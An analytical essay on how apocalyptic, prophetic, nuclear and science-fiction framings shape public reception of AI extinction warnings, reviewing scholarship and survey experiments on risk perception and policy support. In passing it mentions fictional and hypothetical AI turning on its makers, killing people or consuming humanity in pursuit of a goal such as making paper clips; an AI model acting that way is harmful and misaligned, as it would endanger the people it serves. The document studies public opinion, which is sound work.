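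The Book of Daniel is an early apocalypse. Its visions divide history into a set number of periods and show that the last one is nearly over. According to the encyclopedia article *Apocalypse*, the book was a response to the persecution of the Jews under King Antiochus Epiphanes in about 168 BCE. All the apocalypses include a judgement of the dead, and in most of those that deal with history, a radically new world replaces the present one. In 4 Ezra, one of the bleakest, all creation returns to silence, but only for seven days.

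Collins (2016), in *The Genre Apocalypse Reconsidered*, acknowledged that genres have "fuzzy edges" and that some books fit the definition without being typical.

In secular use, as in "climate apocalypse", the word just means a catastrophe, whereas believers may look forward to the biblical apocalypse. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, argues in a book extract in ThePrint that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are really "eschatological", meaning that they deal with the end of times but leave out the new beginning. That is a little sweeping, as *Wall-E* ends with humanity returning to a ruined Earth and starting again. Headlines about an AI apocalypse usually leave out the new beginning too, along with the angel and the judgement. Readers who know the Book of Revelation can supply these from memory, but others will probably think only of the destruction.

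### Prophetic memory

Lagerkvist and colleagues compare prominent people in AI to biblical prophets. They start from Erll's idea that groups reuse old patterns without noticing, and describe the Hebrew prophet as one such pattern. Prophets such as Jeremiah spoke to people suffering war and exile under great empires. They claimed to see what was coming, warned of disaster and told their listeners how to survive it. Even a prophecy of doom gave some hope, because it meant that God still cared about the people.

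Lagerkvist and colleagues look for this pattern in tweets, books, interviews and news features about AI. They call its reuse "prophetic memory" and conclude that it gives AI's prophets an authority they never openly claim.

Some of the evidence concerns the language of seeing, as two Hebrew words for a prophet mean "seer" or "visionary". Asked about business opportunities in a 2022 interview, Sam Altman said that the language models "we'll see in the coming years" would seriously challenge Google's search engine. Lagerkvist and colleagues admit that this sounds commonplace, but say that what matters is who is speaking. That reply seems weak. People listen to Altman's forecasts because he runs OpenAI, and they would do so even if they had never heard of the biblical prophets.

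The warnings are a better match. In *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that AI might extinguish the light of consciousness and turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness". Lagerkvist and colleagues compare this with Jeremiah, who looked to the heavens "and they had no light", and with the darkness before creation in Genesis. The images are very similar, but darkness is also a common image for death.

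Their example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points to a different source, film. He told The Guardian in 2024 that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years". The reporter, Tom Lamont, explained this with two film references of his own: "Think Terminator-like apocalypse. Think Matrix hellscape."

Lagerkvist and colleagues turn again to Altman for the promise of renewal. Like the prophets, he offers both doom and salvation. In February 2022 he tweeted that people could colonise space and cure all human diseases. The following year he signed the statement about extinction. At Davos in 2024 he said that companies like his had their "own nervousness" but believed they could manage by putting the technology in people's hands.

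Harari denies being a prophet, which makes him a difficult case for the theory. Lagerkvist and colleagues reply that the prophet Amos also denied it, saying "I am no prophet nor a prophet's son". But if claiming to be a prophet and denying it both fit the pattern, it is hard to think of anything Harari could say that would count against the theory.

Their selection of texts also favoured it. They searched for material that combined AI with the apocalypse, doomsday or the end times, and such a search will find people who sound like prophets. They then chose passages that showed the rhetoric they wanted to study. This is a reasonable way to find examples for close reading, and they say plainly that they were not trying to cover everything.

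Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, explains the logical problem with such arguments, though he doesn't discuss AI. A text influenced by the Bible will probably contain images like those in the Bible, but such images don't prove that the Bible influenced the text. Similarly, a wet driveway doesn't prove that it has rained, because the neighbours' sprinkler may have wet it.

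In one of Jones's examples, two scholars heard an echo of Revelation when President George W. Bush said in 2001 that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". In Revelation, the powerful hide in caves from the wrath of God. But Bush was announcing strikes on Afghanistan, where the Taliban did hide in caves.

Jones thinks scholars should claim a religious influence only where a writer explicitly mentions religious texts, figures or ideas. Otherwise, they can point out a resemblance but can't know its source. By this standard, the quotations about AI show only a resemblance. Lagerkvist and colleagues could answer that the memory they describe is unconscious by definition. But Jones argues that if even the speaker is unaware of an influence, a later interpreter is seldom better able to detect it.

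Another, simpler explanation is that the speakers believe the danger is real. An engineer who thought a dam was about to burst would tell people how soon it might happen, how bad it would be and where to go, and wouldn't need to borrow from the biblical prophets to do so. Both explanations could be true of the same person, since people who are sincerely afraid still have to find words for their fear.

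Lagerkvist and colleagues also suggest that audiences find AI's prophets reassuring, because if AI has prophets then it must want to communicate, and if it communicates there is hope. They didn't ask any readers whether they think this way, and the reasoning seems unusual.

### When the end was good news

Geraci (2008) noticed religious patterns in writing about AI much earlier, when the best-known predictions were cheerful. *Apocalyptic AI* identifies three main features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular science books by writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These writers were frustrated with bodies that learn slowly and then die. They looked forward to a world of intelligent machines, where people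 would copy their minds into computers and live for ever.

On the website AI and Faith, Geraci called this way of talking "a perfect match" with Protestant visions of history and salvation in particular. In those visions, evil seems to be winning its war with good until God creates a perfect world and gives people perfect bodies.

Geraci's parallel is more convincing than the one with the prophets because it is more specific, since very few predictions include a new body, while every warning describes a disaster. Geraci's parallel still falls short of Jones's standard unless the writers mention religion themselves, because people can resent ageing and death without having read St Paul.

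The writers Geraci discusses made promises, while the signatories of the 2023 statement gave a warning. The phrase "the end of the world as we know it" may sound inviting to someone who knows AI from Kurzweil's books but will sound threatening to someone who knows it from recent headlines.

### Six stages and a newspaper feature

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) combines the promise and the threat in a single six-stage story. Thelot finds the same sequence in most religious predictions of a catastrophe followed by a utopia.

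If news about AI follows this sequence, it should appear in an alarming newspaper feature. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation on British newspapers, closely analyses a March 2023 Daily Mail feature whose headline asked whether AI could destroy humanity. The table compares Thelot's stages with Horváthová's description of the feature.

| Stage | Thelot's version for AI | The Daily Mail feature |
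|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | No clear match, though it complains of biased chatbots and greedy companies |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their mortal bodies | Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others warn of catastrophe |
| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is upended | Lost jobs, disrupted education, threats to privacy |
| Existential risk | A superintelligence without human values could end humanity | An AI making paper clips reasons its way to harming people; AI creates weapons of mass destruction |
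| Intervention | A researcher works out how to give AI human values | No saviour; the writer suggests abandoning AI development |
| Utopia | Abundance, life on other planets and digital immortality | None |

The Daily Mail feature fits the middle of the sequence well, but so would a feature about a pandemic, which would also have expert warnings, hardships and a worst case. The Daily Mail feature lacks the rescue and the new world, the most distinctively religious parts, so it is closer to a secular apocalypse than to the Book of Revelation. This is only one article, and a magazine profile of an optimistic AI executive might well include the new world.

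Thelot's AI version also combines different people's beliefs. The prophecy is a warning of cataclysm in the general sequence but a promise in the AI version. That promise comes from optimists, while the idea of existential risk comes mainly from pessimists. Some people, like Altman, talk about both, but many who fear extinction do not expect a digital paradise.

Thelot concludes that because the AI story resembles older ones, its warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This doesn't follow, as Thelot's own example of a secular rescue shows: scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If a real asteroid were approaching, the news would contain prophecy, tribulation and existential risk, and governments would still need to act. Jones warns that "apocalyptic" can be used as a rhetorical weapon to make an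 idea seem irrational without showing that it is wrong.

The essay is more persuasive about judgement, which most AI news leaves out. Religious apocalypses separate the saved from the damned, and Thelot asks who would be saved by a technology that only some people can afford. That is a good question even if the technology never produces a utopia.

### Machines that turn on their makers

Readers can also understand warnings about AI through stories in which a creation turns on its creator. Horváthová traces them from the golem and Prometheus to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films. The word "robot" comes from one of these stories, Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers rise up and wipe out humanity. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear of such creations the "Frankenstein complex".

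Scientists sometimes helped tell the stories. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, worked with Arthur C. Clarke on HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

These stories overlap with nuclear and religious ones. In *The Terminator*, a military computer starts a nuclear war, and its first sequel is subtitled *Judgment Day*. *R.U.R.* ends with two robots falling in love, as a new Adam and Eve. When a journalist mentions the Terminator, one reader may think of the war, another of Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a third of a computer that stopped obeying orders.

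Artificial beings in fiction usually have motives that people can recognise. Frankenstein's creature is lonely and abandoned by his maker, and Čapek's robots rebel against their masters. But Bostrom's example of a dangerous AI doesn't hate anyone. It uses up all the Earth's resources, including the people, because someone told it to make paper clips. A reader who expects an angry robot might dismiss the idea of dangerous AI because software doesn't get angry.

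Horváthová looked for such stories in the British press. She found 196 relevant articles from 33 newspapers, published in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and analysed five in detail. Most of the 196 mentioned existential risk only in passing. She concludes that articles don't often mention science fiction directly, though she still sees a clear link between it and the fear of extinction.

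The science fiction references she did find served different purposes. The Daily Mail feature said that killer robots were no longer a "sci-fi dystopia" but a "battlefield reality", which makes the danger seem closer. In The Guardian, the novelist Stephen Marche used *Star Trek* and *Terminator 2* as good and bad examples of how to approach AI, in an article arguing that the apocalypse isn't coming. So we can't tell from a mention of the Terminator whether the writer is frightened.

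Horváthová chose her five articles for variety, so they can't show how common any pattern is. She is also open about her left-wing politics and her opposition to talk of distant AI dangers. She bases her link between news and fiction more on the history of the idea than on the articles. Part of her argument is that people learn about robots mainly from films, because few have encountered one, and she extends this to AI. That argument was stronger before ChatGPT, because people who use chatbots can now also draw on their own experience of AI, probably as something helpful that makes odd mistakes.

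### Readers who expect the end

Many readers of a headline about an AI apocalypse already expect an apocalypse of some kind. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, quoted in The Conversation's article, 39% of respondents believed they were "living in the end times", but only 10% said that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Many people must therefore think the end times will last a long time, or have only a vague idea of what they involve.

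*End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of 1,409 Americans surveyed believed the world would end within their lifetime. Billet told DW in *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean extinction by the end of the world, while others mean the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into a utopia, or a comet destroying the Earth. The survey therefore doesn't show that a third of respondents expected human extinction.

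The researchers asked participants how soon they thought the end would come, whether humans or a divine force would cause it, whether they personally had any control over it, and whether it would be good or bad. They then randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk, including a technological kind that covered unregulated AI and disinformation. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate, and how much they supported extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

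People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. Those who expected a divine force to end the world were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent a disaster. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that evangelical Protestants and Muslims believed most strongly in a divine cause and also tended to see the end more positively. Nonreligious people scored very low on both measures.

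But religious and nonreligious people overlap in their views. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet said that both groups thought humans play an important role in the fate of the species.

People who saw the end of the world as a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also gave more support to extreme measures against it, which puzzled the researchers. Billet suggested to DW that people who think they have a part to play, and expect a utopia afterwards, can cope with threats that distress others. This explains their tolerance of risk better than their support for extreme measures such as martial law.

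If these patterns carry over to news, readers may understand the word "apocalypse" quite differently. A secular reader is likely to take an "AI apocalypse" to mean a disaster that someone should prevent. A Christian who expects the Second Coming might see AI as a sign that it is near, or might find a headline about an AI apocalypse absurd because they believe the end of the world is up to God. Other Christians see preventing disasters as a religious duty, and the religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July presumably did too.

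All this is conjecture about readers, because Billet and colleagues did not show anyone a news story. Their survey also can't prove that beliefs about the end of the world cause people's attitudes to risk. Only participants assigned to the technological category were asked about AI.

People may not act on what they tell pollsters, either. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said that the end was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. Few seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them, and the post concludes that these people didn't really believe the world was ending. They may have believed it without acting on it, as many smokers believe that smoking kills and still smoke. But people can also tell a pollster that the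 world is ending without facing any consequences if they don't mean it.

### Readers who have heard it before

The American farmer William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in 1843. When that did not happen, some of his followers moved the date to 22 October 1844 and gathered to wait, but Christ did not return then either. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam.

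Secular predictions have a poor record too. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that Western societies have expected technology to destroy civilisation since the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* popularised the idea that mass starvation would bring collapse in the 1970s.

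Landau-Taylor thinks these fears develop in much the same way. Scholars point out, often correctly, that something could destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Some then vividly describe this happening within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these descriptions without the caveats. The public waits for 20 or 30 years and loses interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

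He sees the same thing beginning with AI. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, had to add a note that 2027 was only its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. If 2027 passes quietly, people who remember only the title may count it as another failed prophecy. Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky deliberately avoids giving specific dates. But Yudkowsky told The Guardian that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than 50, and that it could be two years or ten. The two-year period ended in February 2026, and the ten-year period ends in 2034.

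Landau-Taylor offers no surveys showing that the public gets tired of waiting for the end, and the third of Americans who expect it in their lifetime evidently have not. Still, it is plausible that a reader who remembers several failed predictions of apocalypse will take the next one less seriously.

Past false alarms don't show that a new one is false, though they do give readers reason to be wary. Landau-Taylor concedes that the failure of the vivid predictions may, logically, have little bearing on the more careful case for doom. Miller was wrong because he relied on the Book of Daniel to date the Second Coming, and Ehrlich was wrong because he underestimated agriculture. Neither mistake is evidence about what AI systems can do. And since humanity can die out only once, every earlier prediction of extinction would have been wrong even if the next one is right.

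The record does show that widespread alarm and a list of famous names are not enough. Landau-Taylor asks for an argument that covers every step, including the one from "possible" to "soon", and people who warn about AI should be able to provide it.

Some warnings also turn out to be wrong because people act on them. Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the apocalypses that never came, but he reports that most wealthy countries forced industry to clean up in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. According to Lagerkvist and colleagues, one biblical test of a false prophet is whether his predictions prove false. Jonah would have counted as one by that test. He told the people of Nineveh that their city would be destroyed in forty days, but they repented and God spared them, which made Jonah furious.

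## Do these comparisons change how people judge catastrophic AI risk?

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on whether comparisons with nuclear weapons or the apocalypse change how people respond to warnings about AI. In experiments, people who read warnings about AI become somewhat more worried, at least for a few minutes, but there is much less evidence that they go on to act.

Researchers could easily test the effect of a nuclear comparison by giving one group an article that calls AI a danger "on par with nuclear war" and another group the same article without that phrase, then comparing how the two groups judge the risk. Existing studies instead compare a frightening text with a hopeful one, or with no text. They are only indirect evidence about nuclear comparisons, because a frightening text can alarm people in many other ways.

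### The nearest tests

Researchers have tested non-nuclear comparisons for AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a project with 8,255 Americans that began by trying out seven metaphors in interviews. The metaphors compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw. All seven were meant to explain how AI can repeat human bias.

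*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which researchers randomly gave each AI expert one of four passages. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that avoided the subject of extinction. The title of Russell's essay, "Myths and Moonshine", recalls the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". But the passages also differ in author, style and subject, so comparing them can't show the effect of a nuclear allusion.

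The closest test of apocalyptic language is an older study, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Another read that it can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A third group read both statements, and a fourth read only the definition.

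The researchers also varied the pictures. Some people saw none, and others saw film villains, friendly-looking robots, or virtual assistants such as Siri. The villains were Ultron, from an Avengers film, and a Terminator with the logo of Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films. For anyone who knew the plot, that logo was a nuclear cue as well as an apocalyptic one.

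Bingaman and colleagues then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. People who read the warning averaged 2.41, those who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and those who read neither averaged 2.50. The difference between the warning group and the group that read neither could easily be chance. Only the difference between the warning and hopeful groups was statistically significant, and it was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive of AI about 55% of the time.

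The pictures made no clear difference on their own, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful sentence. Perhaps people need the accompanying text to know what to conclude about AI from a picture of a Terminator. If so, a picture of a mushroom cloud above a neutral article might have very little effect.

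This is still weak evidence about apocalyptic language. The warning made three claims in one sentence, so we can't tell how much the last one contributed. The questions were about developing, funding and banning AI, and someone who fears that AI could end humanity may still want public money for research on it. The experiment also ran more than two years before ChatGPT was released, when people had less reason to have an opinion about AI.

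### Does a warning make the danger seem greater?

Longer texts have clearer effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

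The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. Without a correction, three or four of those would look significant by chance alone at the usual threshold.

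Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone can be sure that AI is capable of something without expecting it to happen, so they added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and the size of the impact. But the effects they report for existential risks concern only capability. Their headlines made a catastrophe seem more possible, but these results don't show whether it also seemed more probable or worse.

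Their participants also rated the impact of existential risks about as highly as the impact of present harms. This is strange if taken literally, because human extinction would be far worse than harms such as job loss. People may have pictured something milder than extinction, or they may have given high ratings to anything that sounded serious. A comparison with nuclear war could convey the difference in scale, but nobody has tested whether it does.

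Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, which the author describes in the forum post *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, provides better evidence about likelihood. It reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans in four groups. Three groups each read an article explaining that powerful future AI systems could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth was a control group. One article focused on the risks, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

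The fearful article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". Estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe within five or ten years followed the same pattern. The fearful article therefore made a minority very worried and a larger number less dismissive.

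Johanna tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and so asks readers to interpret the results with caution. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain part of the result.

A warning about AI can have a strong effect without mentioning extinction. In May 2024, researchers gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the dangers of AI. The dangers were fairly ordinary, such as surveillance, serious errors and students who no longer learn to write. Reading about them made people's forecast of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life more negative by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. The article about benefits raised the forecast by only 0.40 points.

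In this experiment, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had only a short definition to read, so it probably kept more of its careless participants, which makes the comparison between the groups less reliable.

Some stories alarm people more than others. Tabi Ward led the study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or chemical weapons designed with AI. Half the stories were about one victim and half gave statistics. Every story increased concern, and the ones about a single victim increased it slightly more, apparently because people found them more vivid. (One caption in the post states the reverse, but the statistics agree with the main text.)

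The difference in concern scores was tiny, at 0.06. The most compelling story was an invented one about a person killed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, so a story can be vivid even if the event hasn't happened. This is a guess, but a nuclear comparison might affect readers more if it began with one survivor of Hiroshima than if it began with the mushroom cloud, which shows no victims.

The most dramatic figures come from the study with the weakest design. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people read one of four short texts and then asked whether it had changed their minds. After about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. The four texts did not differ significantly in their effects. But the study had no control group, 20 of the participants were friends and relatives, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer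 the questioner hopes for. Wilson also wants to build a mass movement that would give AI safety the standing of nuclear non-proliferation.

Wilson's friends often objected that people always panic about new technology and nothing happens. Wilson found it "generally effective" to reply that the world had reduced the risks of nuclear technology because so many people were concerned about it. This is an anecdote from someone trying to persuade people, but researchers could test whether the reply works. Unlike the comparison "as bad as nuclear war", which only conveys how severe the harm could be, it gives an example of successful prevention.

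### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, regardless of why people give the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test it. If it were true of individual readers, people who had just read about extinction should care less about present harms. There was a sign of this in the second experiment, where existential headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was an increase of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

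In the first experiment, however, people who had read headlines about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Overall, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. So worrying more about one danger from AI doesn't seem to make readers worry less about another.

This is good evidence against the hypothesis as a claim about what individuals believe, but weaker evidence about what they pay attention to. Hoes and Gilardi asked all participants about present harms, which reminded them of those harms. A newspaper reader gets no such reminder after an article about extinction, and could think about biased hiring software less often while still reporting the same concern when asked.

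The hypothesis may also be truer of institutions, which have limited time and money, than of readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Survey experiments can't settle whether this happens in institutions, which would require studying budgets, hearings and coverage over several years.

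Even then, it would be hard to show that the talk of extinction was responsible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The first step could be wrong because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. The second could be wrong because companies have their own reasons to worry about present harms, which damage their brands.

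### Credibility and support for policy

In Johanna's experiment, readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which partly cancelled out the effect of the fear. Similarly, readers who think a comparison with nuclear weapons is exaggerated may trust the rest of the article less, although the comparison might gain credibility if it came from someone who had worked on disarmament. Trust also depends on the outlet. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a study of Americans and Dutch people, found that they generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels.

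Support for regulation seems to depend on more than fear. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support, and their effects did not differ significantly. (An automatic summary posted under the study wrongly describes the hopeful article as clearly more effective.) Support was higher among people who were frightened, people who thought regulation would work, and people who found the article credible. A hopeful article can therefore raise support about as much as a frightening one without relying on fear.

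The results were different for a six-month pause in developing some AI systems, where the fearful article had the strongest effect and people who felt hopeful were less supportive. A pause is an emergency measure, so readers who have just learned that researchers are making progress may see less need for one.

The mock news article about ordinary dangers also changed views on policy, but less than it changed beliefs. It reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale but raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by only 0.21. It also made readers slightly less confident (by 0.22 points) that science solves problems without creating new ones, an effect that most people who warn about AI don't intend.

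*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some of these people may have been thinking about what rivals would do with the technology, and that others may have used "risk" to mean that AI is important. The finding is only a correlation, but it fits one lesson readers can draw from the Cold War, that a country facing a terrible weapon should get one too.

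Others draw the opposite lesson, and some people seem to draw both. *Additional data analysis results* is an appendix to a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019 by GovAI, an AI policy research group. Some respondents first read about the risks of an AI arms race with China. All respondents then said whether they thought the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

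The answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 overall and −0.12 among people who had read about the risks of an arms race. Many Americans apparently saw no conflict between joining the race and trying to prevent it, and the United States did both with nuclear weapons. So even if a nuclear comparison persuaded readers that AI was extremely dangerous, we might not be able to predict which policy they would support.

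### From concern to action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

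The jobs theme ranked first, and the theme of children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mainly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract isn't quite right to describe it as the weakest theme in every demographic group.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them would move people to act. Participants also didn't sign a petition or call a politician as part of the test. Because the test treated weapons of mass destruction and existential risk as separate themes, the results don't show how people would respond to a message that combined the two, as the 2023 statement did.

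Trippenbach and colleagues want to build public pressure for regulation that would also reduce the risk of extinction, and they recommend doing this by appealing to everyday concerns. That doesn't mean their result is biased, since people who fear extinction might have preferred to find that talking about it works. But they chose the messages and could test only three on each theme, so one badly written message about a chatbot therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

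A 2026 poll shows the same gap between belief and priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of everyone polled, left AI off their list.

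It is harsh to say these people "don't care". They could name only two issues, and someone who expects a catastrophe in the distant future may still vote on the price of food. Others may have said "likely" without much thought. But a message that raised the 27% to 35% might not change the 6%.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why warnings of extinction don't mobilise people. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. All three tendencies are familiar from other research, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the tendencies explain reactions to AI.

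Trippenbach and colleagues consider a counterexample to the third explanation, the film *The Day After*, which influenced opinion about nuclear war even though no such war had happened. They reply that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983, because millions of people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War and most people had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, a nuclear comparison might make AI risk feel less abstract. But few people now have such memories, and a picture of a ruined city doesn't help anyone imagine how an AI system would cause the destruction.

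A simpler explanation is that people don't know what they could usefully do. Smokers can quit when they learn that smoking causes cancer, but readers can't stop OpenAI when they learn that AI may cause extinction. Johanna's finding that people supported regulation more when they thought it would work fits this explanation. So do the focus groups held by Trippenbach and colleagues, where participants cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Even the most successful theme in the message test may therefore worry people more than it leads them to act.

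Emotion seems to increase people's self-reported interest in AI risk. In Johanna's experiment, readers of both the fearful and the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk about AI risk in the next six months. The effects were fairly small, and nobody followed up to see whether readers did so.

### After the first few minutes

These experiments don't show how long the effects last, because participants answered straight after reading. Outside an experiment, readers see a headline among other headlines, often skip the article, and may come across a rebuttal the next day. When Bingaman and colleagues gave people both the warning and the hopeful sentence, average support for AI (2.55) was close to that of people who had read neither.

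On the other hand, a reader may see the same comparison dozens of times over several years, and small effects could add up. Brewer, who also worked on the film villain experiment, used a survey that followed a national sample of Americans over time. People who used more technology news were more likely to describe AI in terms of social progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. Their use of this news also predicted changes in their support for AI. The survey is closer to real life than an experiment, but people choose their news, so it can't prove that the news changed their views.

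The *Statement on AI Risk* was a large natural test of a nuclear comparison, but it had no control group. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out in May 2023, though they started from a very low level. Later events, such as Britain's AI safety summit that November, had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose together with searches about the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure of interest, and the comparison may have influenced people who never searched.

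The samples limit the conclusions too. Bingaman and colleagues used a nationally representative panel, but several other researchers recruited people who are paid to answer online surveys. Nearly all the participants were American, with some from Britain and Australia. Memories of nuclear weapons differ between countries, so an effect found in the United States might be larger, smaller or quite different in Japan.

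### Polls that ask about AI and nuclear war

Polls can't show what caused an opinion, but they do show how far people already see AI and nuclear war as similar dangers. GovAI's 2019 survey is the most detailed early example. It asked Americans how likely each of 15 global risks was and how large its impact would be. These are seven of them:

| Risk | Average estimated likelihood | Average impact score |
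|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

Americans thought harm from AI was almost as likely as harm from weapons of mass destruction, but much less severe. Weapons of mass destruction had the highest impact score of all 15 risks, and AI had the second lowest. To accept that AI was "on par with nukes," someone with these views would have had to change their mind much more about how bad an AI disaster could be than about how probable it was. But the phrase they rated, "harmful consequences of AI," is vague, and many people may have been thinking of lost jobs.

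Later researchers asked about more specific dangers. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), 400 American voters and 120 AI experts gave separate ratings for the likelihood and the impact of 18 scenarios, including existential ones and an AI arms race. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that both groups consider catastrophic risks unlikely.

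Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* reports that in 2023, when asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 42% of Americans chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. The share choosing AI depends heavily on the format of the question. In other polling from around that time, which let people choose up to three causes, about 17% included AI or robots. Many people evidently ranked AI second or third rather than first.

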